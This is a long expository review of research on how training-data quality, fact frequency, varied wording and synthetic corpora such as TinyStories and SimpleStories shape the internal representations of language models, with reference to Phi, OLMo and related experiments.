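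This experiment is good evidence that a feature's frequency affects its entanglement, at least in a tiny model. It doesn't test whether removing features helps the ones that remain, because there were 12 features throughout. It suggests that training on textbooks should give a model a clearer direction for photosynthesis, which they discuss often, but a less clear one for insults, which they rarely contain. Li and colleagues drew the second conclusion and then added toxic text to the training data of a larger model, OLMo-1B.

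Making one feature clearer can also make others more entangled. Three directions in a plane, spaced as evenly as possible, each have an entanglement of 0.5. If they are rearranged so that one is 75 degrees from both others, its entanglement falls to 0.26, but the other two are then only 30 degrees apart and theirs rises to 0.87. A corpus that emphasises some subjects could therefore make their features clearer and those of other subjects less clear.

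### When overlap does harm

Entanglement measures the angle between directions, but the harm also depends on how often the features are active together. In the example with two pairs of opposites, each feature has an entanglement of 1, the worst possible, yet the model restores them almost perfectly. When only one feature in a pair is active, its opposite gets a negative value, which ReLU turns into zero, so the two cancel only when both are active.

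*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) proposes a measure called effective interference, which multiplies the overlap between two features' directions by the average product of their coefficients. If two features overlap by 0.5 and are active together in one passage out of 1,000, each with a coefficient of 2, their effective interference is 0.5 × 2 × 2 × 0.001, or 0.002. Two features with the same coefficients that overlap by only 0.05 but are active together in one passage out of ten score 0.02, ten times as much.

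This weakens the case for removing noise. A feature that responds to casino advertisements is almost never active in a passage about photosynthesis, so it can share a direction with a biology feature without much harm to the model's predictions. The overlap will also hardly affect a researcher who reads the biology feature on biology texts. In steering, however, the researcher adds a feature to hidden states where it would not normally occur, so pushing the model toward photosynthesis could also push it toward casinos. Any benefit of this kind from removing noise is therefore more likely to appear in tests of steering than in the accuracy of probes on ordinary text.

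Overlap can even help a model learn. Chen and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce 1,024 features, some much more frequent than others. Without compression, a network learned the common features first and the rare ones much later. For one typical mix of frequencies, its loss fell in proportion to t^(−0.09), where t is training time. Networks that had to compress the features into fewer dimensions learned common and rare ones in parallel, and for much of training their loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/t. The compressed networks ended with a higher loss, and Chen and colleagues fixed the overlapping directions at random instead of letting the networks learn them. But if language models behave similarly, a model with less overlap might be slower to learn rare features.

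### What junk data costs a model

The best evidence that noise wastes capacity comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They generated biographies of imaginary people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and a work city determined by the employer. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on these biographies, with varied wording, and calculated the minimum number of bits needed to reproduce the facts as accurately as each model did. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, compared with about 1 bit for models trained on each fact 100 times.

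Allen-Zhu and Li then added junk, so that only one eighth of the training tokens came from the useful biographies. The junk was biographies of 100 million other people, far too many for the models to learn. At first, each useful fact still appeared 100 times, which meant training for eight times as long. They later increased the number of appearances.

| Junk in the training text | Times each useful fact appeared | Useful facts stored, compared with 100 appearances and no junk |
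|---|---|---|
| 7/8, about 100 million people | 100 | up to 20 times fewer |
| 7/8, about 100 million people | 300 | 3 times fewer |
| 7/8, about 100 million people | 600 | 1.5 times fewer |
| 7/8, about 100 million people | 1,000 | 1.3 times fewer |
| 7/8, about 1,000 people | 100 | the same |
| 7/8, about 100 million people, with a marker on useful text | 100 | 2 times fewer |
| 7/8, about 100 million people, with a marker on useful text | 300 | the same |

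The loss in the first row is enormous, even though each useful fact appeared in training just as often as before. Even 1,000 appearances did not fully make up for it. Without junk, 1,000 appearances would have doubled the amount stored, so the models still lost more than half of their capacity.

But Allen-Zhu and Li note that the models learned a negligible amount of the junk, so it didn't take the place of useful facts. It slowed the learning of those facts, and longer training recovered much of the loss. The argument about limited room assumes that noise leaves unwanted features in the finished model, and these results give that assumption little support.

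The biography experiments also suggest that the noise readers find most annoying is not the most harmful. Junk about only 1,000 people, repeated in endless variations, did no harm, so a cookie notice that appears on millions of pages should do less harm than long lists of unique serial numbers. Repetition may still do other damage. Hernandez and colleagues found that repeating a small part of the data weakened a model's ability to copy from earlier text, an ability the biography experiments did not test.

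The marker was a single special token at the start of every useful biography. The models learned on their own during training to prioritize text with this token. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that putting a web address such as wikipedia.org at the start of each document would work the same way. A developer could therefore avoid much of the harm from junk without removing any of it. This fits the suggestion by Mohri and colleagues that a large enough model can handle good and bad text separately.

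All of these figures measure how much a model stores, and give little information about how it stores it. But when Allen-Zhu and Li removed the last layer of a model that was nearly full, it lost much more than one layer's share of its knowledge. They compare this to a safe with several combination locks, where every part has to be in place. The observation seems to come from models trained only on useful biographies. If so, a model trained on text with no junk can still have its knowledge spread across layers in a complicated way.

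### What happens when features occur together

Elhage and colleagues mostly studied features that occur independently. In real text, "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, and these correlations change how a network arranges its features. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks like those of Elhage and colleagues on Wikipedia text. They divided the text into about 1.8 million chunks and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each. The networks had to compress the record for each chunk to 1,000 numbers or fewer and then reconstruct it. Because the features were words, the researchers knew exactly what the networks should represent.

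The network put related words in overlapping directions, so when "December" and "Christmas" were both present, the direction for "December" helped it restore "Christmas". The directions for the 12 months formed a circle, because each month tends to appear with its neighbours. Words connected with the Beatles were too rare to have directions of their own. The network could hardly restore "Beatles" when it appeared alone, but the surrounding words improved the result in 81% of the chunks that contained it.

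High entanglement between related features can therefore be a sign that a model has learned how things in the world are connected. This still makes it harder for a researcher to change one feature alone, because the network partly infers "Beatles" from the band members' names. Curated text would not obviously reduce this kind of overlap, because the overlap comes from connections between related ideas, and a good textbook makes those connections more consistently than a forum does.

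Network size and training settings also mattered. The clusters of related words were distinct when the network compressed the list to 200 numbers, and weaker at 800. They returned at 800 when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, which penalizes large parameters. Giving each of 10,000 words its own full-length direction takes much larger parameters in total than a shared arrangement does. Word frequency also affected the result. As the network got wider, the months became nearly perpendicular while Roman numerals still overlapped.

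Formulaic text could even lead a model to merge features completely. If two features vary equally and have a correlation of r, the difference between them accounts for (1 − r)/2 of their combined variation. At a correlation of 0.5, that is 25%, and a model that ignores the difference will often be wrong. The share falls to 2.5% at a correlation of 0.95, and a model that is short of room may benefit from using one direction for both features.

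Suppose every Python function in a synthetic corpus comes with a friendly explanation. A model trained on it might have one direction for "code with a friendly explanation", while a model trained on the web, where much code has no explanation, would need separate directions for code and for friendly explanations. The first model could look cleaner, with fewer directions and less overlap between them, but nobody could use its single direction to get code without the friendly explanation. A comparison of the two models would have to include unusual combinations, such as unexplained code, to detect this problem.

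This is a prediction, since Prieto and colleagues did not compare formulaic text with varied text. If it is correct, the Phi team's effort to vary topics and audiences in its synthetic textbooks matters, because a corpus without that variety could be free of noise and still teach a model to treat separate things as one.

Some orderly shapes don't depend on features occurring together. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to answer questions such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver, with every pair of cities appearing only once. The network arranged the cities as a map because the coordinates were useful for calculating the answers. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the directions representing the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only those directions. A corpus can therefore also shape a model's structure through the problems it contains,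 and textbooks may have more problems that require such calculations than ordinary web pages do.

### When a model mirrors the structure of its data

If the process behind a text has separate parts, a model may learn to represent them separately. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested this with five hidden processes that ran in parallel. At each step, every process produced a symbol, and the researchers combined the five symbols into one of 432 tokens. The transformer received only these tokens and was not told that each one combined five symbols.

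To predict the next token, the model has to keep track of the state of every process. Each of the five processes has three basic states, so there are 3⁵, or 243, combinations. Representing the probabilities of all the combinations takes 242 dimensions. Tracking each process separately takes only two dimensions per process, or 10 in total. Separate tracking loses no information if the processes are conditionally independent, meaning that, given the tokens, further information about one process would not change the probabilities for the others.

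The model learned to track the processes separately, which takes fewer dimensions than the combined method. Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to account for 95% of the variation in the model's hidden states. After training it took 11, close to the 10 that separate tracking requires and far from the 135 that the combined method would need by the same measure. The directions for different processes were also nearly at right angles. The same thing happened when later processes depended on the symbols of earlier ones, as long as the condition still held.

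Larger models also represented the processes separately, even though a model with 480 dimensions had plenty of room for all 242 dimensions. Neither a lack of room nor the removal of unwanted features can explain this. The tidy structure came from how the data was constructed and from a tendency in how transformers learn.

Shai and colleagues then added noise by replacing some tokens with random ones. This links the processes in a way that the simple method can't represent. If the latest token might be random, the model can infer less from it about all five processes at once, so its conclusions about them are no longer independent. With up to 5% random tokens, the structure hardly changed. From 10% upward, the models needed more and more dimensions. In every case, they learned the simple structure first and only later added dimensions to predict more accurately.

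This is the most direct evidence that noise can make a model's internals more complicated. But the threshold is high, because few web corpora with even basic cleaning are likely to contain 10% random tokens. A badly written forum post has a different kind of fault, since it is still mostly predictable English. The extra dimensions were also useful, because they let the model allow for the possibility that a token was fake. A model trained on perfectly clean text would have a simpler structure but probably cope less well with corrupted input.

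### Networks that give the same output by different means

The strongest objection to the whole argument is that good data may not lead to good structure. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose that ordinary training tends to produce fractured, entangled representations. A representation is fractured if the network uses separate mechanisms for what should be one concept, such as one way of counting bricks and another of counting apples. It is entangled if changing one behaviour disturbs others that should be independent, which is a broader sense of the word than the measure based on angles.

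Their main evidence comes from very small networks that draw pictures. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. Because the only inputs are positions, a researcher can display every neuron's activity as an image and see how the network builds the picture. Some of these networks, including one that draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites from sets of 15 random variations.

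Kumar and colleagues built a network with the same layers as the Picbreeder skull network, gave it random parameters, and trained it to draw the same skull using gradient descent, the usual training method. The two pictures look identical, but the networks are very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, the left and right halves are symmetrical from the early layers on, and different neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, most neurons show irregular patches, and the symmetry appears only in the final picture.

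Kumar and colleagues also changed one parameter at a time. In the Picbreeder network, some changes opened the mouth or made the skull wink, while the rest of the face kept its shape. Similar changes in the trained network distorted the picture in meaningless ways. The researchers selected the examples they show but published the complete set. The trained network might have had the same clean features in a rotated form, which would make single neurons look messy. To test this, they looked along other directions and changed parameters in random combinations, but the difference between the networks remained.

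The trained network received the correct colour for every pixel of a nearly symmetrical pattern, and it still learned a disorganised solution. At least in this case, clean data was not enough to produce an organised one.

Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning made the difference. In the skull image's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything like a face, so later generations inherited it. The network trained by gradient descent was fitted directly to the finished picture and learned each half separately. Kumar and colleagues suspect language models have a similar problem with arithmetic, because the models are trained on calculus at the same time and may develop a makeshift version of arithmetic just for calculus. A textbook teaches simple material first, but that helps only if training preserves the order, and developers usually shuffle documents. The researchers doubt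 that anyone could work out the right order for everything by hand.

These networks are very different from a language model. Each one learned a single picture, and people guided the search that produced the better version. Picbreeder's method also starts with tiny networks and enlarges them gradually, which may have helped. For language models, much of the evidence comes from their behaviour. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 answered correctly with both. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that more examples may have led GPT-4 to a single method of adding, though it may instead have learned more separate ones. They cite studies of other models' internals that found collections of rules of thumb rather than one general method, but none of this compares models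 trained on different text.

Shai and colleagues think their own results justify more optimism, because their transformers learned a well-organised representation by gradient descent. The two findings are compatible. The transformers were trained on a huge number of combinations of the five processes, while the skull network was trained on a single skull. Its mouth never opened and its eyes never closed, so the data contained no evidence that these features could vary separately. Kumar and colleagues accept that many examples of such variation could help. If this explanation is right, a corpus needs variety to produce clean structure, and a filter that removes unusual text could do harm even if everything it keeps is well written.

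A follow-up study changed the structure without changing the data. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network alongside the one that draws the picture. It compresses the activity pattern of each neuron to as few as two numbers and then tries to restore it. The drawing network's loss includes the error of that reconstruction:

total loss = error in the picture + λ · error in the reconstruction

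The constant λ sets how much the second term counts. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so training pushes the drawing network to develop them. Making the network's activity weaker doesn't help, because the method first rescales every pattern to a standard size. Networks trained to draw a butterfly produced nearly identical pictures with and without the extra term, but their internal patterns followed the butterfly's symmetry much better with it.

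Sheppard and colleagues also trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic with remainders. Such models often memorise their training examples quickly but learn to solve new ones only much later. With weight decay alone, one model fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve nearly all the new ones. The best version of the method cut the typical number of steps by a factor of about 12. Without weight decay, it cut the number by a factor of more than 100.

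The butterfly networks are judged better organised because of how their neurons look, and the method directly rewards patterns that are easy to compress. The faster learning is firmer evidence that the structure is useful. Sheppard and colleagues leave language models to future work, so it is still unknown whether changing how a model like Phi-2 is trained would clarify its internal structure more than changing its training text.

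## How often a fact must appear before it is stored in a simple form

Besides removing noise, curation changes how often each fact appears in the corpus and in how many different wordings. Science textbooks mention chlorophyll with photosynthesis far more often than the same amount of web text does, and hardly ever mention a lower-league footballer with his club. Both frequency and wording seem to affect how simply a model stores a fact. Some of the evidence comes from the internals of language models trained on ordinary text, which is rare for this subject.

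### Counting facts in the training text

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested whether the frequency of facts in a corpus predicts how simply a model represents them. They used 25 factual relations, such as countries and their largest cities or companies and their chief executives, with 10,488 different subjects and objects. For each relation they fitted a linear relational embedding (LRE), a single linear map that approximates how the model gets from subject to object.

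To fit the map for musicians and their instruments, they gave the model eight prompts such as "Miles Davis plays the", each after a few completed examples. In each prompt they recorded s, the hidden state for the musician, and o, the hidden state from which the model predicts the instrument. They also calculated J, a matrix showing how a tiny change in each number of s would change each number of o. Then they averaged over the eight prompts:

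W = average of J

b = average of (o − Js)

Suppose s and o were single numbers, and one prompt gave s = 2, o = 7 and a slope of 3. The line through that point is o = 3s + 1. One map works for the whole relation if the other seven prompts give almost the same line, but if their slopes differ widely, the average describes none of them. Merullo and colleagues also multiplied W by a constant for each relation, because the averaged slope tends to be too shallow.

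Their main score, causality, is the share of attempts in which an edit calculated from the LRE switches the model's prediction, for example from Miles Davis's trumpet to another musician's guitar. They preferred it to faithfulness because a model early in training may give one answer to nearly every question, and an LRE that always gives that answer would score well on faithfulness.

To measure frequencies, they used two OLMo models, whose developers published enough information to reconstruct every training batch. They counted each time a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence, over about 2 trillion tokens. Earlier research had found such counts to be a good proxy for how often a fact is stated, although a sequence can mention Miles Davis and a trumpet without stating that he played it. They repeated the measurements at eight stages of OLMo's training. They also tested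 GPT-J, an older model trained on the Pile, for which they had only approximate counts from the whole corpus.

In the OLMo models, causality had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the pairs in a relation appeared together. The correlations with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) and the object alone (0.59) were weaker. Above a certain average count, the LREs were almost perfect, with a mean causality over 0.9:

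| Model | Parameters | Average appearances per pair needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | 4,447 |

The stage of training made little difference. A relation that had passed the threshold by 41 billion tokens very likely had a good LRE at that point. The smaller model needed more appearances, although Merullo and colleagues note that three models are too few to establish that size has an effect.

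A model can also recall facts correctly without storing them in a simple form. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the causality of that relation was only 44%. Each star and its constellation had appeared together in the training data about 21 times on average.

These results are correlational, and common relations differ from rare ones in other ways, such as the variety of documents that mention them. *Rewriting History* (2025) provides some causal evidence about learning, though not about linear structure. It reports that adding documents relevant to a fact generally helped models learn it and removing them generally suppressed that learning, with exceptions in both directions. The thresholds are also averages over whole relations, so they do not show that each fact needs 1,000 appearances. A few famous pairs could raise the average for a relation made up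 mostly of obscure ones.

### What the thresholds would mean for Phi

Phi-1.5 was trained on five passes over a corpus of about 30 billion tokens. For a pair to appear 1,000 times in training, the corpus has to contain it about 200 times, or once in every 150 million tokens. But phi-1.5 has only 1.3 billion parameters, so OLMo-1B's threshold of 4,447 appearances is probably a better guide, and the corpus would have to contain a pair about 890 times to reach it. Phi-2 was trained on between five and six passes over 250 billion tokens, so its corpus would need to contain a pair roughly 180 times to reach 1,000 appearances and 790 times to reach 4,447.

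This arithmetic assumes that reading a passage for the fifth time counts as much as reading a new one, which Merullo and colleagues did not test.

Given such a threshold, a textbook corpus could also help by stating facts more often, even if it were no better written than web text. Suppose a fact appears once per billion tokens of web text and once per 100 million tokens of textbooks. Then 150 billion training tokens would contain it 150 times if they came from the web and 1,500 times if they came from textbooks. Only the second count exceeds GPT-J's threshold.

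Merullo and colleagues also used a model's LREs to estimate how often terms appeared in its training corpus. They fitted the method on OLMo and tested it on GPT-J. For objects such as "Brown University", 65% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% when they used only the model's probabilities and accuracy. The LRE method was much less useful for estimating how often two terms appeared together. A researcher could try it on Phi-2's undisclosed corpus, but with errors this large, the estimates would be rough.

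### The same facts in different words

In natural text, facts that appear more often also appear in more varied wording. A corpus that mentions Miles Davis and the trumpet 1,000 times probably does so in hundreds of different sentences, so the OLMo results can't separate the effect of frequency from that of variety. Allen-Zhu and Li separated the two in 2023, in biography experiments that preceded their work on junk data.

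They invented 100,000 people with the same six attributes as in that later work, such as birth date and work city, and wrote one sentence about each attribute using one of about 50 templates. In the simplest corpus, each person had one biography, with the sentences in the same order for everyone. They trained a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters on this corpus for about 540 passes. In other versions, each person had up to five biographies, with new wording, a new sentence order or both. The number of training steps stayed the same, so with five biographies per person, each biography came up about 108 times and each fact still came up about 540 times.

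Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned each model on questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. They also trained probes on the last layer's hidden states to find where in a biography each attribute became readable. The probes were nearly linear, with a small adjustment to the model's input layer.

| Biographies of each person | Employer readable before any attribute is given | Questions answered correctly |
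|---|---|---|
| One, fixed order | about 2% | 9.7% |
| One, shuffled | 21% | 4.4% |
| Five, same sentences in different orders | 97% | 70% |
| Five, different wording in a fixed order | 5.5% | 41% |
| Five, different wording and order | 99.9% | 96.6% |

(The 21% is less impressive than it looks. In a sixth of the shuffled biographies the employer comes first, so the model is about to write it when the probe takes its reading.)

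The model trained on single biographies in a fixed order had memorised the text, predicting the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. But the probe could not identify the employer until just before the employer's name, where the probe's accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned which employer follows a particular combination of birth date, university and major, instead of linking the employer to the person, so a question that gives only the person's name lacks the details the model needs to recall the employer.

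Even after 1,350 passes, a model with 682 million parameters failed almost completely on new people. That is more appearances than GPT-J needed for a near-perfect LRE, though the two experiments measure different things. The arithmetic for Phi may therefore be too optimistic. A thousand appearances could well be enough if they come from 200 varied passages repeated five times, but probably not if they come from a single repeated passage.

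Shuffling the order of the attributes helped more than rewording the sentences. When the order is fixed, the earlier attributes always predict the later ones, however the sentences are phrased. Shuffling makes those cues unreliable, so the name becomes the best cue. Repeating the full name in every sentence had a similar effect. With five wordings in a fixed order, it raised the probe's accuracy for the employer from 5.5% to 98%. Writing style can therefore affect a model's internal structure even when each fact appears equally often. A textbook that repeats "the mitochondrion" where a forum post has "it" may help a model attach facts to the right term.

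Exercises may help too. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. Many textbooks also combine explanations with questions.

Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, offer a mathematical account of why wording matters. In their simplified model, pretraining stores each fact under the phrases used to express it, such as "was born in" or "is a native of". Fine-tuning then teaches the model to connect a question with those phrases. If the fine-tuning examples cover too few of a fact's phrases, the model may be unable to retrieve it.

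Suppose there are 100 possible phrases and 50 facts in the fine-tuning set. If pretraining expressed each fact with one random phrase, the fine-tuning facts would cover about 40 phrases, and about 60% of the other facts would use a phrase that wasn't covered. With five phrases per fact, the fine-tuning facts would cover about 92 phrases, and almost every other fact would have at least one covered phrase. Under the theory, one covered phrase is better than none, but the actual condition is more complicated than this example. The theory also assumes that different subjects and phrases start out in perpendicular directions, so it can't predict how much features will overlap.

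### Does rewording help in ordinary training?

Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models only on biographies, and the effect is less clear when the facts are a small part of a larger corpus. *Hubble* (2025) describes models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, with biographies inserted among ordinary text. In one version, every repetition of a biography was a new paraphrase. Personal details could still be extracted from these models, but less effectively than from models trained on exact copies. Part of that gap may come from the test, since a prompt close to the original biography favours a model that has memorised it word for word.

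Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, found that the benefit of paraphrasing depends on batch size, the amount of text a model processes each time before it adjusts its parameters. They continued training OLMo 2 models on 36 recent scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports. With small batches, exact repeats stopped helping after about 20 exposures and then did harm, while paraphrases kept helping until about 40. With larger batches, the advantage of paraphrasing shrank or disappeared, probably because each batch contained more unrelated text, which, like paraphrasing, prevents overfitting. This could explain why Allen-Zhu and Li found a large gain from paraphrasing with batches of 96 sequences, while another team found that it did harm with batches of 2,048.

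Rewriting documents in new formats helped more than paraphrasing them. Lee and colleagues had a language model turn each document into a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. Every version of the experiment used the same number of tokens about the document. In the setup closest to real pretraining, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 42.1% on questions that required combining facts after training on the original documents, 41.7% with paraphrases, and 49.2% with both paraphrases and the new formats.

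Two of their results count against textbook quality as the cause. Textbook chapters, blog posts, and question-and-answer text worked about equally well. Across eleven ways of generating the text, larger or more knowledgeable models did not produce better results, and the model with the least knowledge of the subjects produced the best. The amount of distinct text a model generated predicted the results better than its size or knowledge did. Variety in how the subject was explained seems to have mattered more than genre or expertise.

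Lee and colleagues also compared the models' parameters before and after training. Paraphrases changed the MLP parameters most. Adding the rewritten versions reduced the total change and moved more of it to the middle and final layers. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a more general and efficient way of storing knowledge. That is possible, but a small parameter change can still produce a tangled representation. Probes like Allen-Zhu and Li's would test the interpretation more directly. The 1-billion-parameter model gained little from the rewriting and didn't show the same pattern across layers, so the benefit may be small in a model the size of phi-1.5.

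Repetitive training can also make other facts harder to use. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on invented facts, such as that a certain metal melts when cooled. Models trained on repeated statements could often recite a fact but not apply it, for example to work out that the metal could not hold liquid nitrogen. More repeats did not consistently help, but training on 24 varied examples did. After learning 20 facts one after another, a model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19, compared with 46% for a model trained on varied examples.

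In another experiment, how well a model could use a fact depended on the wording of the facts it learned later, and the wording of the earlier fact had no clear effect. Even when a model had forgotten a fact and failed every question about it, it usually gave the original statement a higher probability than it had before learning the fact. O'Neill and colleagues measured only outputs, and fine-tuning on one fact at a time is very different from pretraining. But if pretraining works similarly, formulaic text could make it harder for a model to use knowledge it learned from better sources.

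### What happens to rare facts

A training run has a fixed number of tokens, so a corpus that mentions some facts more often must mention others less. Textbooks should help a model form simple representations of the facts they cover, if their wording varies. Facts that appear mainly on unselected web pages may be missing from a curated corpus or too rare in it for the model to form simple representations of them. The weak factual recall of Microsoft's trial model trained only on synthetic data fits this prediction, although nobody has reported how that model stored the facts it knew.

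*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied this trade-off with synthetic biographies that were reworded and shuffled each time. The models first learned general patterns, such as which cities are common birthplaces. They then went through a plateau, during which they learned almost nothing about particular people, before they learned individual facts.

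During the plateau, the attention heads were learning to attend to the person's name. To test whether this caused the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model from scratch with the attention patterns of a model that had already passed it. The new model learned individual facts without a plateau. A model therefore has to develop a way to retrieve facts before it can store many of them efficiently.

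Mentioning some people more often than others made the plateau shorter. The researchers made the frequency of the i-th most common person proportional to 1/i^α, so α = 0 gives everyone the same frequency. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8. With 64,000 people and α = 0.7, the most common person appears about 2,300 times as often as the rarest. But after the plateau, the model learned the rarest people slowly, and equal frequencies worked better. The best approach was to train on a small group first and then on everyone.

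Zucchet and colleagues suggest using synthetic data early in pretraining for this reason. Microsoft trained Phi-3 in the reverse order, starting with filtered web text. If the biography results carry over to real corpora, a narrow curated corpus may be most useful for teaching a model to retrieve facts, and broader text could supply the rare facts later.

Common facts can also improve how a model stores rare ones. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, to a corpus in which everyone else had one shuffled biography. After fine-tuning on questions about the celebrities, the model's accuracy on questions about the other people was 86.8%, compared with 4.4% without the celebrities. The text about those people had not changed, but probes showed that the model linked their attributes more directly to their names. A rare fact may therefore not need hundreds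 of appearances if the model has learned a good way to store similar facts.

The format has to be similar, however. The gain was smaller when the two groups' biographies followed different conventions, such as a shuffled order for one and a fixed order for the other. Adding Wikipedia articles and books instead of celebrity biographies did not solve the problem. So well-organised textbooks might do little to simplify how a model stores a rare fact that appears only in a forum argument.

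To separate frequency from quality, a researcher could train one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, count the pairs in both corpora, and compare LREs for relations with the same count. If the LREs are equally good, the filter works by changing frequencies, and a developer could get the same benefit by repeating the facts in varied wording. If the filtered model's LREs are better, something else about the text matters. *LMEnt* (2025) provides a starting point, with 12 models and a pretraining corpus in which every mention of a person, place or other entity is labelled.

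Allen-Zhu and Li recommend that developers who want to keep rare facts have a small language model rewrite the important passages in several ways before pretraining. The small model can do this without having learned the facts, because it only rephrases the text it is given.

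## Models trained on text written by other models

Synthetic text, which made up most of phi-1.5's training data, can have the strengths of a good textbook, but it can also be formulaic. Few studies have examined how training on it affects a model's internals. In one small model, stock phrases and garbled characters left visible marks in the weights (parameters). In another study, as models were trained repeatedly on their own output, the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) built to read them fit them less well. Neither study compared a model trained from scratch on synthetic text with an otherwise identical model trained on human writing.

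### TinyStories and very small models

In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked how small a language model could be and still write coherent English. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories in words that a three- or four-year-old would understand. Plain requests produced very repetitive stories, so each request included a verb, a noun and an adjective drawn at random from a list of about 1,500 words. Many requests also asked for a feature such as a plot twist or a bad ending. Models with under 10 million parameters learned to write fluent stories from this corpus. GPT-2 Small, which is more than ten times as large and learned from web text, rarely stays coherent for more than a few words.

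Eldan and Li then looked inside two of their models. One had a single layer with 16 attention heads, and they recorded where each head attended in a story about two children looking for a banana. Several heads attended to tokens a fixed distance back, with a different distance for each head. Others seemed to attend based on meaning. In one head, "the" and "a" attended to "banana", in another they attended to "park", and in a third most words attended to the children's names. This division makes sense, because a model can often predict a word like "and" from nearby words but needs the wider story to predict "banana". The division was imperfect, since the "the" in "the park" also attended to "banana".

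Eldan and Li ran 20 stories through a model with 1 million parameters and listed the tokens that activated each neuron most. They looked at the first two neurons in the second-to-last layer, an arbitrary choice because neurons have no natural order. One responded to pronouns that were the subject of a sentence, and the other to actions such as "pushed". The first neuron in another layer responded to adjectives. The neuron with the highest activation in the whole model responded to the first mention of the main character. They did the same for two neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and neither had an apparent role.

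They call these findings "preliminary evidence" and their analysis "by no means exhaustive". They also attribute the clarity to the models' size, suggesting that smaller networks are easier to understand.

The comparison can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of training text, because GPT-2 XL is about 1,500 times as large as the other model and was trained on web pages. Assuming the usual ratio of neurons to hidden-state dimensions, the small model has about 2,000 neurons and GPT-2 XL has over 300,000, so two neurons are a tiny sample of the larger model. The test text also consisted of children's stories from TinyStories, on which a GPT-2 XL neuron that responds to legal terms would look meaningless even if its role were clear on other text.

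Two more models would help separate the effect of simple text from that of small size: one with 1.5 billion parameters trained on TinyStories, and one with 1 million trained on web text. But the second would barely produce English, so its neurons might be hard to interpret only because it had learned so little. The two effects are hard to separate because a small model needs simple text to become fluent enough to be worth studying.

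The stories are simple in several ways, with a small vocabulary, short sentences, few topics and similar plots. Lee (2025), in *Readability ≠ Learnability*, argues that researchers need to be more precise about which properties of a text help small models acquire abilities. Interpretability research needs the same precision. If the neurons are easy to interpret because the plots are alike, a varied textbook written in plain words would not have the same effect.

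A model trained on a narrow corpus may also have fewer kinds of features to find. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents five-layer models trained on TinyStories as a test bed for interpretability. Their neurons respond to surface patterns of syntax, the states of characters and simple storytelling conventions. According to the paper, models of this size are too small to have features for abstract reasoning and world knowledge. Predicting children's stories also requires little of either. A neuron for adjectives is easy to recognise partly because "adjective" is a simple concept, while a neuron that helps with contract law might be hard to recognise even in a very orderly model.

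TinyStories therefore helps interpretability mainly by making tiny models useful. That benefit doesn't apply to Phi-2, which is far larger and learned from text about science, code and everyday life.

### SimpleStories and the marks that text leaves in weights

Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues built a replacement for TinyStories because they found it formulaic and flawed (*Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, 2025). In TinyStories, 59% of the stories contained the phrase "once upon a time", and the corpus also had duplicates, garbled characters and some graphic violence.

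GPT-4o-mini, a newer OpenAI model, wrote about 2 million stories in English and another 2 million in Japanese. Each prompt specified a theme, a topic, a style and a narrative feature, all chosen from long lists. One sample prompt calls for stories about responsibility that include secret societies, have a lyric style and use inner monologue. Half of the prompts also specified a grammatical feature, such as the passive voice, and one third specified a kind of author to imitate, such as a pedant or "someone curious".

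The prompt also required the first word of the story to be a particular part of speech and start with a particular letter, such as a noun beginning with "p". Stories that open with the same words tend to continue in similar ways, so varying the first word makes them diverge from the start.

| | TinyStories | SimpleStories |
|---|---|---|
| Most common four-word phrase | "once upon a time", in 59.4% of stories | "took a deep breath", in 7.5% |
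| Second most common | "there was a little", in 28.2% | "the sun began to", in 5.0% |
| Stories with at least one of the corpus's 100 most common grammatical patterns | 100% | 88.9% |
| Average length | 175 words | 225 words |
| Average US school grade needed to read it | 2.6 | 3.1 |

"Once upon a time" is not among the 20 most common phrases in SimpleStories, so at most about 2% of the stories contain it. The stories are also longer, which gives any phrase more chances to appear, so these figures slightly understate the fall in repetition. GPT-4o-mini still repeated some wording. About 3% of the stories contain "a girl named Mia", and many characters feel a spark, a rush or the weight of something.

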